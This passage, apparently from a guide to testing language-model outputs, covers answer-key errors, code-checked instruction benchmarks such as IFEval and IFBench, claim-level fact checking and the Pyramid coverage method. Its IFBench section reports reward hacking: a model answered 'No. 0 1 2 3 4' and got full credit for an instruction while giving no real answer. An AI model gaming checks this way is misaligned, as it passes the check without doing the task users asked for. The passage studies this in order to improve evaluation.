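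Better references may help more than extra ones. Many collections use text scraped from news sites as references. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced these with summaries by two large language models. Averaged over three collections, the correlation between BERTScore's ranking of systems and people's relevance ratings rose from 0.43 to about 0.74. For ROUGE-L, it rose from 0.44 to between 0.61 and 0.64. This is a big improvement for ranking systems, but a check on one output would still compare Summary C with something like Summary A.

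### Short answers and wrong keys

Reference answers work much better when a question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. Even then, the same answer can be written in many ways. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight P. The stored answer was √6P/18 and the model answered P/(3√6). These are equal, but the grading program compared how the formulas were written and gave the model zero.

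One way around this is to ask for a number. If P is 1, both formulas give 0.136, and a program only has to allow for rounding. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked for numbers in 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Most of the work then went into writing the questions instead of checking the answers. One problem originally asked for a formula for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light in a material. The researchers added values for the quantities, two axion masses to try, and the units and order for the two results. They considered having a judge model compare the formulas instead, but decided that this would add another source of error.

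The best system, GPT-6 Astra with web search and other tools, solved 49 of the 50 problems. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but when Chandra and colleagues took these back to the experts who wrote the problems, the experts found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. In every case, the corrected answer matched Astra's. The researchers also found two questions that didn't specify which convention to use, so they changed the answer key to accept the choices the systems had made.

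These problems are common in physics tests. Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine 308 apparent model errors from six widely used sets of questions:

| Cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed question or wrong stored answer | 194 | 63% |
| Grader rejected a correct answer | 95 | 31% |
| The model was wrong | 19 | 6% |

One flawed question required an energy but did not specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the two give results that differ by a factor of four. The 6% is not the models' overall error rate, because for four of the six sets the physicists looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, where one would expect to find bad questions. After they repaired 29 of 50 condensed-matter problems and dropped one, the model's score on that set rose from 61% to 87% with the same grading method.

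Errors in a numerical answer key mostly make models look worse than they are. A wrong key rejects the right number, and a model is unlikely to produce the same wrong number by chance. By contrast, a wrong label for a spam filter can lead to a false rejection or a false acceptance, because the filter has only two possible outputs.

Errors in the answer key also matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong. If a model gets 40% of 1,000 questions wrong, grading against the key will reject about 430 of its answers, 30 of which are correct. If a better model gets 2% wrong, grading will reject about 69 answers, 49 of which are correct. For a strong model, then, it is worth having an expert reread the rejected answers. This won't catch a wrong answer that matches an error in the key, which could happen if the model learned the published mistake during training.

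## Writing single properties as code

A tester can check a few conditions that any acceptable answer must meet, instead of using a similarity score to judge the whole answer at once. Testers call these conditions properties. The transit agency's rule that each summary must include the replacement route was one example. Many properties need only a line or two of code, and the code returns the same result every time it runs on the same output.

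### From "helpful" and "accurate" to properties

People usually ask for broad qualities, such as a support chatbot that is "helpful" and "accurate", and someone then has to work out which properties those words require. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) derives three properties from each word for a chatbot that answers questions from a company's documents. The table lists these six, plus a seventh that shows the limits of checking with code and models, and gives a plausible way to check each.

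| Word | Property | Checked by | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Replies within five seconds | Code | Compare two timestamps |
| Helpful | Avoids jargon | Code, then a model | Search for listed terms; a judge model may catch unlisted ones |
| Helpful | Gives the customer a next step | Model | A step can have too many wordings for a search |
| Accurate | Dates and numbers match the documents | Code, in part | Look each one up in the documents |
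| Accurate | The documents support every claim | Model | Compare each claim with the documents |
| Accurate | Declines when the documents lack the answer | Code or model | Code works if the tester knows which questions have no answer and the chatbot must decline in fixed words |
| Helpful | The customer's problem goes away | Person | Ask the customer |

Even when a property can be checked with plain code, someone first has to set the response time limit at five seconds rather than ten and decide which words are jargon. The properties also capture only part of what a word like "helpful" means. A chatbot that instantly replied "Please try again later" would be fast and free of jargon, but not helpful.

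Most real tests mix methods. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent handling a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the refund went through, that it was no more than 100, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. A judge model grades whether the agent showed empathy.

Anthropic also advises that everything a check tests should be clear from the task description. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that work at a computer's command line, found problems with unstated requirements. If a task asked for a script without saying where to save it, and the test looked in one particular folder, the test could falsely reject a working script saved elsewhere.

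### Six checks for the bridge summary

Suppose an editor wants a one-sentence summary of the Mill Bridge item in English. It must have no more than 20 words, name the bridge, use only numbers from the item and avoid sensational words. In the Python programming language, the checks might look like this:

```python
import re

NUMBER = r"\d+|\b(?:two|three|four|five|six|seven|eight|nine|ten|eleven|twelve)\b"
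BANNED = {"shocking", "chaos", "outrage"}
COMMON = {"the", "to", "in", "is", "of", "for", "and", "will"}

def words(text):
    return set(re.findall(r"\w+", text.lower()))

def numbers(text):
    return set(re.findall(NUMBER, text.lower()))

checks = {
    "length":   len(summary.split()) <= 20,
    "name":     "Mill Bridge" in summary,
    "numbers":  numbers(summary) <= numbers(source),
    "banned":   not (words(summary) & BANNED),
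    "format":   bool(re.fullmatch(r"[A-Z][^.!?\n]*\.", summary)),
    "language": len(words(summary) & COMMON) >= 2,
}
passed = all(checks.values())
```

The number check passes if every number in the summary is also in the news item. The format check requires a capital letter at the start, a period at the end, and no other sentence-ending punctuation or line break. The language check is crude and passes if the summary has at least two common English words. The last column below is for a new summary, "Mill Bridge is in the news."

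| Check | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | New summary (useless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 17 words, pass | 16 words, pass | 17 words, pass | 6 words, pass |
| Name | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Numbers | "eleven", "4", pass | none, pass | "eleven", "4", pass | none, pass |
| Banned words | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Format | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Language | pass | pass | pass | pass |

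All four summaries pass every check. Accepting Summary B is an improvement over the similarity scores, but the checks also accept Summary C, because "eleven" is in the news item and the code doesn't check the word after it. The new summary is true but gives the reader no information about the bridge. "The council voted to keep Mill Bridge open" would pass too.

The checks also reject good summaries. "Mill Bridge will shut for 11 months from March" fails because the news item has "eleven" rather than "11". "Mill Bridge closes in March, so buses will use King St. instead" fails because the code treats the period after "St" as the end of a sentence.

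A tester who noticed the error in Summary C could check whether each number and the word after it appear together in the news item. "Eleven weeks" doesn't, so C would now fail, and A and B would still pass. But "Mill Bridge will reopen in March after eleven months of repairs" would also pass, although March is when the bridge closes. And a correct summary that mentioned "an eleven-month closure" would now fail. Code like this catches only the kinds of mistakes its author thought of, and a new summary can always contain a different kind.

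### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary if every acceptable output meets it, and sufficient if every output that meets it is acceptable. Write S for the acceptable set and P<sub>1</sub> to P<sub>6</sub> for the sets of texts that meet each of the editor's six conditions. If all six are necessary, then

S ⊆ P<sub>1</sub> ∩ P<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ P<sub>6</sub>

which means that every acceptable summary is among the texts that meet all six. The reverse need not hold, and Summary C is a counterexample. So failing a necessary condition settles the matter, but passing all of them doesn't. In the terms Barr and colleagues use, such a check would be complete but not sound.

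Necessary conditions are sometimes sufficient together. For example, the output of a program that sorts a list of numbers must be in order and contain exactly the same numbers as the input. An empty list meets the first condition and an unsorted copy of the input meets the second, but only the correctly sorted list meets both. The two conditions are sufficient because "sorted" has an exact definition. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a good summary, so a tester can keep adding conditions without knowing how many are still missing.

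Adding conditions can also cause more good outputs to be rejected, because the code only approximates each condition. Suppose each check wrongly rejects 2% of good outputs, independently of the others. Six checks would reject about 11% of good outputs, and twenty would reject about 33%. Some conditions may also be unnecessary. For example, few readers would object to a 21-word summary.

Still, these checks are worth having because they take almost no compute to run, and a failure usually shows exactly what went wrong. A tester can run them first and send only the outputs that pass to a judge model or human reader.

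### Benchmarks of checkable instructions

Researchers have built entire benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, out of properties like these. The best known is IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). Zhou, Lu and colleagues saw no clear standard for judging instructions like "write with a funny tone", so they kept only those that a simple program can verify, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or no commas. IFEval has 25 types of these instructions and 541 prompts, and a model passes a prompt only if its output follows every checkable instruction in it. GPT-4 passed 77% of the prompts.

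One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, where, and when, and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word limit, so an output with the wrong name, place and year would pass.

Zhou and colleagues also ran into false rejections. If a model was told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and it put the sentence in bold, the formatting marks made an exact comparison fail. They added a looser score, which tests eight versions of each output, with and without the formatting marks, the first line and the last line. The output passes if any version does. This raised GPT-4's score to 79%, but they point out that it can also cause false acceptances. An output over its word limit may pass once the program has removed a line.

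Models now score near the top on IFEval. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed Qwen3.5-27B at 95% in June 2026. Some of this progress was probably specific to IFEval's 25 types of instruction. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which adds 58 new types of checkable instruction to real users' requests. Leading models such as Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. The researchers concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's types. Overfitting likely explains part of the drop, but some of it must come from harder tasks, because the researchers had also looked for challenging instructions, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

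IFBench scores have since risen as well. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page had Grok 4.3 in first place with 83.3%.

Models still struggle to follow several instructions together. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spread up to three IFBench instructions over conversations of four to ten user messages, then checked whether the final reply followed all of them. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%, though newer models now exist. For most models, the pass rate with three instructions was only about a third of the rate with one. Conversation length made no detectable difference.

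Instructions can also contradict each other. If one asks for at least 100 words and another for fewer than 20, no output can pass both checks. Xu and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight tries.

The main gap in the code-checked scores is that they don't measure whether the output answers the request. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found a case where DeepSeek V4 Pro was told to include exactly five numbers in its answer and replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This earned full credit on IFBench, but three judge models gave it an average of 2 out of 10 as an answer. Without the instruction about numbers, the model's answer to the same request scored 9.33.

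The researchers then compared several leading models. All of them answered well without the extra instructions, but when the instructions were added, the models with higher IFBench scores tended to lose more quality and give worse answers. Some loss is unavoidable. One IFBench instruction requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, and Pyatkin and colleagues note that the best one-sentence summary of a text probably wouldn't do that. But the loss in "No. 0 1 2 3 4" was mostly avoidable, since a real answer could easily include five numbers.

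This makes IFBench rankings hard to interpret. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind the benchmark, reported in May that Claude Opus 4.7 scored under 59% on it, despite ranking near the top of Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability. Ai2 attributes this to companies mostly training models for other skills, such as coding. But a model that prioritized the request over an awkward instruction would also score low, and the IFBench score can't distinguish between these two causes.

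One remedy is to test the content too. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) has models write documents from an outline, with separate requirements for each section. In an article on the Ice Hockey World Championships, one section must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times, which code can check. It must also explain how the championships began, which a judge model assesses. An output that followed all the formatting rules without saying anything meaningful would score close to zero. However, the judge model is less dependable than code. Compared with human graders, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.73.

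### Checking one output against another

All of these properties concern a single output. Testers can also check how two outputs relate by changing the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, then checking for that effect. This is called metamorphic testing. In the earlier example, the tester adds a blank line to an email and confirms that the spam filter's answer stays the same.

For the bridge summary, the tester could reword the news item so that it begins "Mill Bridge will shut for eleven months, starting in March, after the city council backed the plan 7–2 on Tuesday." The facts are the same, so the new summary shouldn't contradict the first. The tester could also change "eleven months" to "eight months", and a summary that still gave eleven would then be wrong.

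*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang et al., 2025) recommends rewording inputs to see how stable a model's outputs are. An equality test is too strict here, because a model might produce Summary A from the original item and Summary B from the reworded one, and both are correct. The check has to look for conflicts instead. Summary A gives a length for the closure and Summary B doesn't, so they don't conflict. They would conflict if one gave the length as eleven months and the other as eleven weeks.

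A conflict shows that at least one of the two summaries is wrong, but not which one. If 20% of pairs conflict, then at least 10% of the summaries contain an error. Agreement doesn't show that either summary is correct. A model that wrote "eleven weeks" every time would pass the rewording test, and so would one that always returned "Mill Bridge is in the news."

### Right once and right every time

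To measure how often a model is both consistent and correct, a tester needs known answers as well as reworded questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides both in a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Answers can differ within a family, so a judge model compares each output with the stored answer or grading criteria for that question.

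Each model answered every question six times. The single-try score is the share of all answers that were right. The strictest score estimates the chance that four answers to each of the four questions, 16 in all, would be right:

- for one question with c right answers out of 6: C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)
- for a family: the product of these values for its four questions

Here C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose 4 items from n. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly on all six tries and the fourth on five of six. Its single-try score is 23/24, or 96%. For the fourth question, 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six answers avoid the mistake, so the family score is 33%.

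| Model | Single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Much of the gap arises because a model has to get all 16 right. If Opus 5.5's mistakes had been spread at random, it would have done so only about 23% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because its failures were concentrated on certain questions. Refusals, which count as failures, lowered the actual figure by 4.4 points. The questions are also not a representative sample of easy tasks, since the researchers kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual people answered 91% of the original questions correctly, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores, but they weren't tested on the variants.

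On average, about half of the shortfall from 100% came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. By comparing repeated answers, a tester without an answer key could notice many of the questions the model got right only sometimes, but would miss those where it repeated the same wrong answer.

The variants were useful because a model that failed one question in a family often got the other three right every time. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but models made very few errors on the other three questions. But good variants are hard to write. After testing the original questions on people, Kelly and colleagues still discarded 115 of the remaining 251 families for faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers or variants that changed the task.

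### When a better prompt breaks something

Developers often add general advice to a prompt, hoping to improve every answer. Commey tested this on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using code checks for several tasks. In the retrieval task, the models answered questions from supplied text, and the code checked for citation markers and expected words. In the extraction task, the models had to return information in JSON, a strict data format. The table shows how many of the 30 cases in each task passed every check before and after Commey added generic rules.

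| Model | Retrieval: before | Retrieval: after | Extraction: before | Extraction: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26 | 9 | 4 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19 | 22 | 0 | 2 |

The same rules improved Qwen's results on extraction but made them much worse on the other task. A developer who tested only extraction would have kept the rules. Rerunning the checks on every task after each prompt change takes little effort and would have revealed the drop before any user saw it.

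The experiment used only 30 partly template-made cases per task, ran each one once, and tested two models far weaker than current ones. Commey also wrote both the prompts and the checks. The fall from 26 to 9 is too big to put down to chance alone, but we can't infer much from it about how often generic rules cause harm elsewhere. The checks tested only for markers and words, so the result also doesn't show whether Qwen's answers became less accurate or simply stopped citing the text in the required form.

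## Checking a summary's claims and coverage against its source

Searching an answer for markers and words, as Commey's checks do, doesn't show whether the answer is accurate. For a summary, a tester can learn more by replacing "is it good?" with two narrower questions: does the source support every claim in the summary, and does the summary cover what matters? A summary can pass the first check and fail the second. For example, the news item supports "Mill Bridge is in the news", but that summary leaves out everything a reader would want to know.

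### One claim at a time

To check support, a program cuts the summary into claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves. For each claim, it finds the relevant passage in the source and asks a language model whether the passage supports the claim. Then it reports the share that passed:

```
claims    = split(summary)
supported = [supports(find_passage(source, c), c) for c in claims]
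share     = sum(supported) / len(claims)
```

Summary C contains five claims:

| Claim in Summary C | Passage in the news item | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close Mill Bridge | "voted 7–2 on Tuesday to close Mill Bridge" | yes |
| The closure starts in March | "from March" | yes |
| The closure lasts eleven weeks | "for eleven months" | no |
| The closure is for repairs | "Repairs will cost $4 million" | yes |
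| The repairs cost $4 million | "Repairs will cost $4 million" | yes |

Summary C scores 80%. Summary A makes the same claims but with "eleven months", so it scores 100%. Summary B also scores 100%. Its three claims are that the bridge shuts in March, that buses will use King Street and that east-bank shops fear losing trade. Nobody had to foresee that a summary might confuse weeks with months, whereas the author of a code check would have to.

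Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced this score in *FActScore*. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into claims, and a second group checked every claim against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 58% of the claims in a ChatGPT biography and 71% of those in a PerplexityAI one. Judging whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

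Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so the researchers also built an automatic checker that estimated the overall scores with an error of less than 2%. Its individual verdicts may be less reliable than that figure suggests, because false rejections and false acceptances can cancel out in an average.

Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the score: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly meet these assumptions. The Mill Bridge summaries don't meet the second, because a wrong closure length would mislead readers much more than a wrong weekday for the vote. The score also doesn't measure what a text leaves out, so a model can raise its score by saying less.

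### Every claim or most claims

A tester needs a threshold to turn the share into a pass or fail. With a threshold of 75%, Summary C passes. Researchers usually call a summary faithful only if the source supports every statement in it, and C fails under that definition.

People don't always apply the strict rule, which judges a summary by its lowest-scoring sentence, even when they are supposed to. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four collections in which people had labeled whole summaries as faithful or not. Five open language models judged each sentence, and the study compared the human labels with the lowest sentence verdict and with the average. The labels matched the average more closely for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

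Mistakes by the models could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm changes the lowest verdict completely but the average only a little. So the researchers reread 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had called faithful, and found that 61 contained an error. This is better evidence than the correlations, and it means that a checker that applies the strict rule correctly will disagree with some human labels and seem less accurate than it is.

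But the strict rule is more likely to wrongly fail a long output, because each additional claim is another chance for a false rejection. A ChatGPT biography in the *FActScore* experiment had about 35 claims. If a checker wrongly rejected 5% of supported claims, each independently, even a perfect biography of that length would fail 83% of the time. A person can reduce this problem by rereading only the claims that failed.

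### Where the steps break

Claims can lose their meaning when a program extracts them from a text. One test item reads "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" refers to. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) gathered claims from 14 public test sets and used a language model to discard those that were unclear or uncheckable on their own. The model discarded about 42% of the claims.

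A program can rewrite each claim to restore its context, but *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a conflict between doing this and isolating facts. Sometimes the error is in the connection between two facts. "Mill Bridge will close because shop owners fear losing customers" is false, but a careless split gives "Mill Bridge will close" and "shop owners fear losing customers", and the news item supports both. Splitting too little can also hide errors. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), models tended to accept statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

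Strong checkers may not need claims split into smaller parts. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to split the claims in 12 test sets before giving them to ten checkers, and no checker's average score changed by more than half a point. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) hypothesizes that splitting helps only when each part comes with its own evidence and a reliable verdict. Even if splitting doesn't improve accuracy, it shows an editor which part of the summary to fix.

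The search for a passage can also fail, though this hardly matters for a three-sentence news item, which the model can read in full. Min and colleagues examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked as unsupported and found that three of the marks were wrong. One of the three claims was that Zamfir Arbore had worked for *Românul*, which appears on Wikipedia's page about *Românul* but not on its page about Arbore.

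Then there is the question of how much inference to allow. The news item never says that the bridge will close *for* repairs, but nearly every reader would conclude this. "The bridge should reopen the following February" requires counting eleven months from March. Seo and colleagues sorted 159 disputed test items by the main reason for the dispute:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The source is incomplete or only hints at the fact | 38% |
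| The wording has more than one reasonable meaning | 30% |
| The verdict depends on outside knowledge | 20% |
| The verdict depends on rounding or precision | 10% |
| Other | 3% |

In one item, the verdict on the summary depended on knowing that "United" and "the Red Devils" are the same football club. A tester can settle some disputes like this by telling the checker whether to allow common knowledge or rounded numbers.

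A support check also fails a statement that is true but absent from the source, like the earlier mention of the bridge's closure ten years ago. But if the reporter got the cost wrong, the check passes any summary that repeats the mistake.

Finally, a summary can mislead without containing an unsupported claim. Suppose the news item had added that the closure still needed the governor's approval. It would still fully support the claim "The council voted to close Mill Bridge", but many readers would take the closure as settled. *The Warrant Gap* puts such cases in a separate category that its own method doesn't solve. To catch them, a check has to cover what the summary leaves out.

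### How accurate the checkers are

Si and colleagues compared general models with smaller ones trained specifically to check claims. The scores below are averages over the 12 test sets. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a checker can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

| Checker | Type | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | Specialized, 8 billion parameters | 86.4 |
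| GPT-5.2 | General | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | General | 84.4 |
| o3 | General | 82.1 |
| MiniCheck | Specialized, 7 billion parameters | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | General | 76.1 |

Checking 1,200 samples cost about 10 cents with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2, so a tester with many outputs may not need a leading general model.

Experiments in 2026 found similar or higher accuracy on other material. In *DocScope* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched human verdicts on the factual consistency of answers about long documents roughly 91% of the time. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models agreed with two annotators between 80% and 95% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash caught all 46 claims that one annotator had marked as unsupported. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the other annotator had accepted, which the researchers attributed to the model's stricter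 standard for overstatement.

Grading how faithful a text is seems harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), Claude Opus 5 gave exactly the same rating as the human annotators for about 70% of texts, though it came within one point for 89% of the larger sample.

Some of the remaining errors belong to the labels. Seo and colleagues inspected 344 cases, out of 1,749, in which at least one model disagreed with the human label and gave reasons that three judge models found sound. The label was wrong in 117 cases and debatable in 159, so the model was clearly wrong in only 68. After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the debatable items, the macro-F1 of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4. (The 12 test sets in the table above had already had this cleaning.)

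*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach with two older collections of news summaries. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the original labels 86% to 89% of the time. When both models disagreed with a label, two people reviewed the case, and they sided with the models 71% of the time in one collection and 87% in the other. The reviewers could read the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. But they rarely sided with GPT-5 Mini when it was the only one to disagree, so they didn't simply defer to the models.

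### Planting errors to test a checker

If human labels are unreliable, a tester can insert a known error into a correct summary, as in Summary C, which has one wrong word. A good checker should pass A and fail C.

*SummExecEdit* (Thorat, Laban and Wu, 2024) is a benchmark built this way. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus chose a phrase in a correct summary, wrote a replacement that would make the summary wrong, and explained the error, leaving the rest of the summary unchanged. In an earlier benchmark, models had rewritten whole summaries and often made several obvious changes at once, which made the errors easy to find. *SummExecEdit* also excludes any edit that GPT-4 Turbo classified as a change of date, a change of number or a switch to an opposite. The error in Summary C might well have been excluded as too easy.

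The finished benchmark has 2,121 summaries with planted errors and 2,120 correct ones, from ten kinds of text, including news, podcasts and sales calls. The table shows four of the 22 models tested. The third column can be calculated from the other two because the benchmark is split almost evenly between the two kinds of summary.

| Model | Planted errors caught | Correct summaries accepted | Accuracy |
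|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | 94% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 74% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 20% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 98% | 54% |

The two small models had the same accuracy, barely better than guessing, but Llama rejected nearly everything while Mistral accepted nearly everything. A tester who measured only the share of planted errors caught would have picked Llama.

Thorat and colleagues also asked the models to explain each error. Claude 3 Opus did best on detection and explanation combined, with a joint score of 0.49 out of 1. It caught 67% of the errors, and its explanations of those averaged 0.73. Of 350 faulty explanations the researchers examined from the various models, 45% attributed the error to an unrelated part of the text. A checker can therefore be right to reject a summary but misidentify the error, and an editor who trusted its explanation would correct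 the wrong words. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to how current checkers perform. The errors that every model missed are more informative: details with no basis in the source, faulty inferences and slight shifts of meaning.

Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, argues that planted errors are easier to check than wrong answers that a model writes freely. If a program replaces a number in a correct sentence, a simple comparison of the two texts shows whether the replacement took place. A freely written wrong answer is not a known edit of the correct one, so someone has to read it to know whether it is a proper test item.

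The argument comes from a mistake in Ballı's own experiment. A language model was supposed to write wrong answers in Turkish, but a length limit meant for a different step cut them off after a few words. Most contained only the start of a phrase like "Of course", and 12% were identical to the correct answer. One judge model then picked the correct answer only 64% of the time, compared with 96% in English. The gap remained when Ballı increased the sample from 50 to 500, and the model's training seemed to explain it. It disappeared once Ballı read the answers and fixed the limit. In a separate test, a program that was supposed to change a number in each of 50 sentences was set to skip 20 of them, and comparing the texts identified all 20.

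For freely written items, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 from each source before calculating anything. Reading 13 gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item if 30% are faulty, but if only 10% are faulty, the same chance requires reading 44.

The ready-made verdict can be wrong, however, because comparing the texts shows only that the words changed, not that the summary became wrong. Changing "customers" to "shoppers" in the Mill Bridge item would pass the comparison but introduce no error. In a pilot study for SummExecEdit, the researchers judged that 6% to 8% of the otherwise suitable edits by the two models they later used left the summary consistent with its source. One of their published examples changes Coriolanus from "an enemy" to "a traitor" to the people and his country. In Shakespeare's play, a tribune calls him a traitor to the people just before his banishment, so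 the edit is an error only if the excerpt given to the models omits that line.

Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes models make on their own. Ballı acknowledges that planted errors can sound unnatural and cover only the types their author thought of. For example, a checker that catches every swapped number may still miss a misleading causal claim.

### Weighing content by how many people include it

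Both A and B pass a support check, but that check doesn't measure which of them covers the important facts. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) introduced the best-known method for measuring coverage, the Pyramid method. Several people summarize the same source, and an annotator marks the pieces of information, called content units, that recur in different words. Each unit's weight is the number of human summaries that contain it. In one example, four people summarized articles about the Lockerbie bombing. All four mentioned that two Libyans stood accused, so that unit has a weight of 4, while the year of the indictment, 1991, has a weight of 3 because three of them gave it.

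The score for a new summary is:

- total = the weights of all its content units, added up (a unit that no human included counts as 0)
- best = the highest total possible with the same number of units
- Pyramid score = total / best

Suppose four ordinary newspaper readers summarize the Mill Bridge item, and then four bus passengers do the same. Their invented weights might look like this:

| Content unit | Weight: newspaper readers | Weight: bus passengers | In A? | In B? | In C? |
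|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Bridge will close | 4 | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| It will close for eleven months | 4 | 3 | yes | no | wrong |
| The closure starts in March | 3 | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| The council voted for it | 3 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Repairs will cost $4 million | 3 | 0 | yes | no | yes |
| Buses will use King Street | 1 | 4 | no | yes | no |
| East-bank shops fear losing customers | 1 | 2 | no | yes | no |
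| The vote was 7–2 | 1 | 0 | no | no | no |

With the newspaper readers' weights, Summary B's four units total 4 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 9. The four highest-weighted units total 14, so B scores 9/14, or 0.64. A scores 17/17, or 1. C gets no credit for "eleven weeks" but keeps its other units, so it scores 13/17, or 0.76. B therefore scores lower than C, even though B is entirely correct and C contains an error.

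With the bus passengers' weights, B scores 13/14 (0.93), A scores 11/16 (0.69), and C scores 8/16 (0.50). The only difference between the two cases is who set the weights.

A tester needs several human summaries to compare against, because people choose different facts to include. Nenkova and colleagues found that the same new summary could score anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8, depending on which single human summary they compared it with. They recommend using four or five human summaries, and they treat summaries whose scores differ by less than 0.06 as about equally informative.

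### Smaller units and better agreement

Annotators also have to agree on which units a summary contains. Researchers often measure this agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When Nenkova and colleagues had volunteers match summaries to pyramids at a 2005 evaluation, agreement ranged from 0.49 to 0.68.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) simplified the task in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*. They took one reference summary per article, wrote out its facts as short sentences called atomic content units, and asked crowd workers whether each unit was present in a new summary. The score is the share of units present. Agreement among the workers rose to 0.75, but this covers only the matching, because the researchers wrote all the units themselves. They concede that a practical definition of an atomic fact may be impossible.

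*QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) aims to make the units more systematic by using questions and answers for each verb. "A British firm developed the vaccine" becomes "Who developed something?" and "What did someone develop?". A summary that mentions the vaccine's development but not the firm earns partial credit. This method produced 17 units per reference summary, versus 11 atomic content units for the same texts. Crowd workers wrote the questions, and their agreement on which answers were present was 0.74, about the same as with atomic content units.

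Both scores measure only recall, so a copy of the entire source would score 100%. Both research teams therefore also report versions that penalize length. Both protocols also drop the weights, so only the content of the reference summary counts, all of it equally. If Summary A were the reference, B would score 40% because it contains two of A's five facts, and C would score 80%. These scores would depend on the choice of A even if the annotators agreed perfectly on the matches.

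Language models can do much of this work. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (Nawrath, Nowak et al., 2024) compared human-written content units with units from GPT-4, using a smaller model to find them in new summaries. For comparing whole systems, scores from GPT-4's units correlated with human Pyramid scores almost as well as scores from human units did, and treating each sentence as a unit worked about as well. But a check on one output has to judge an individual summary, and human units were clearly better for that when the summaries were short. On a collection with reference summaries of about 20 words, the correlations were 0.70 with human units, 0.58 with GPT-4's and 0.37 with whole sentences.

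### Why importance is harder to encode

To look for a content unit, the checker tests whether the summary supports a claim on a list, just as the support check tests whether the news item supports a claim in the summary. A model that can do one check can largely do the other, and the hard part is deciding what goes on the list.

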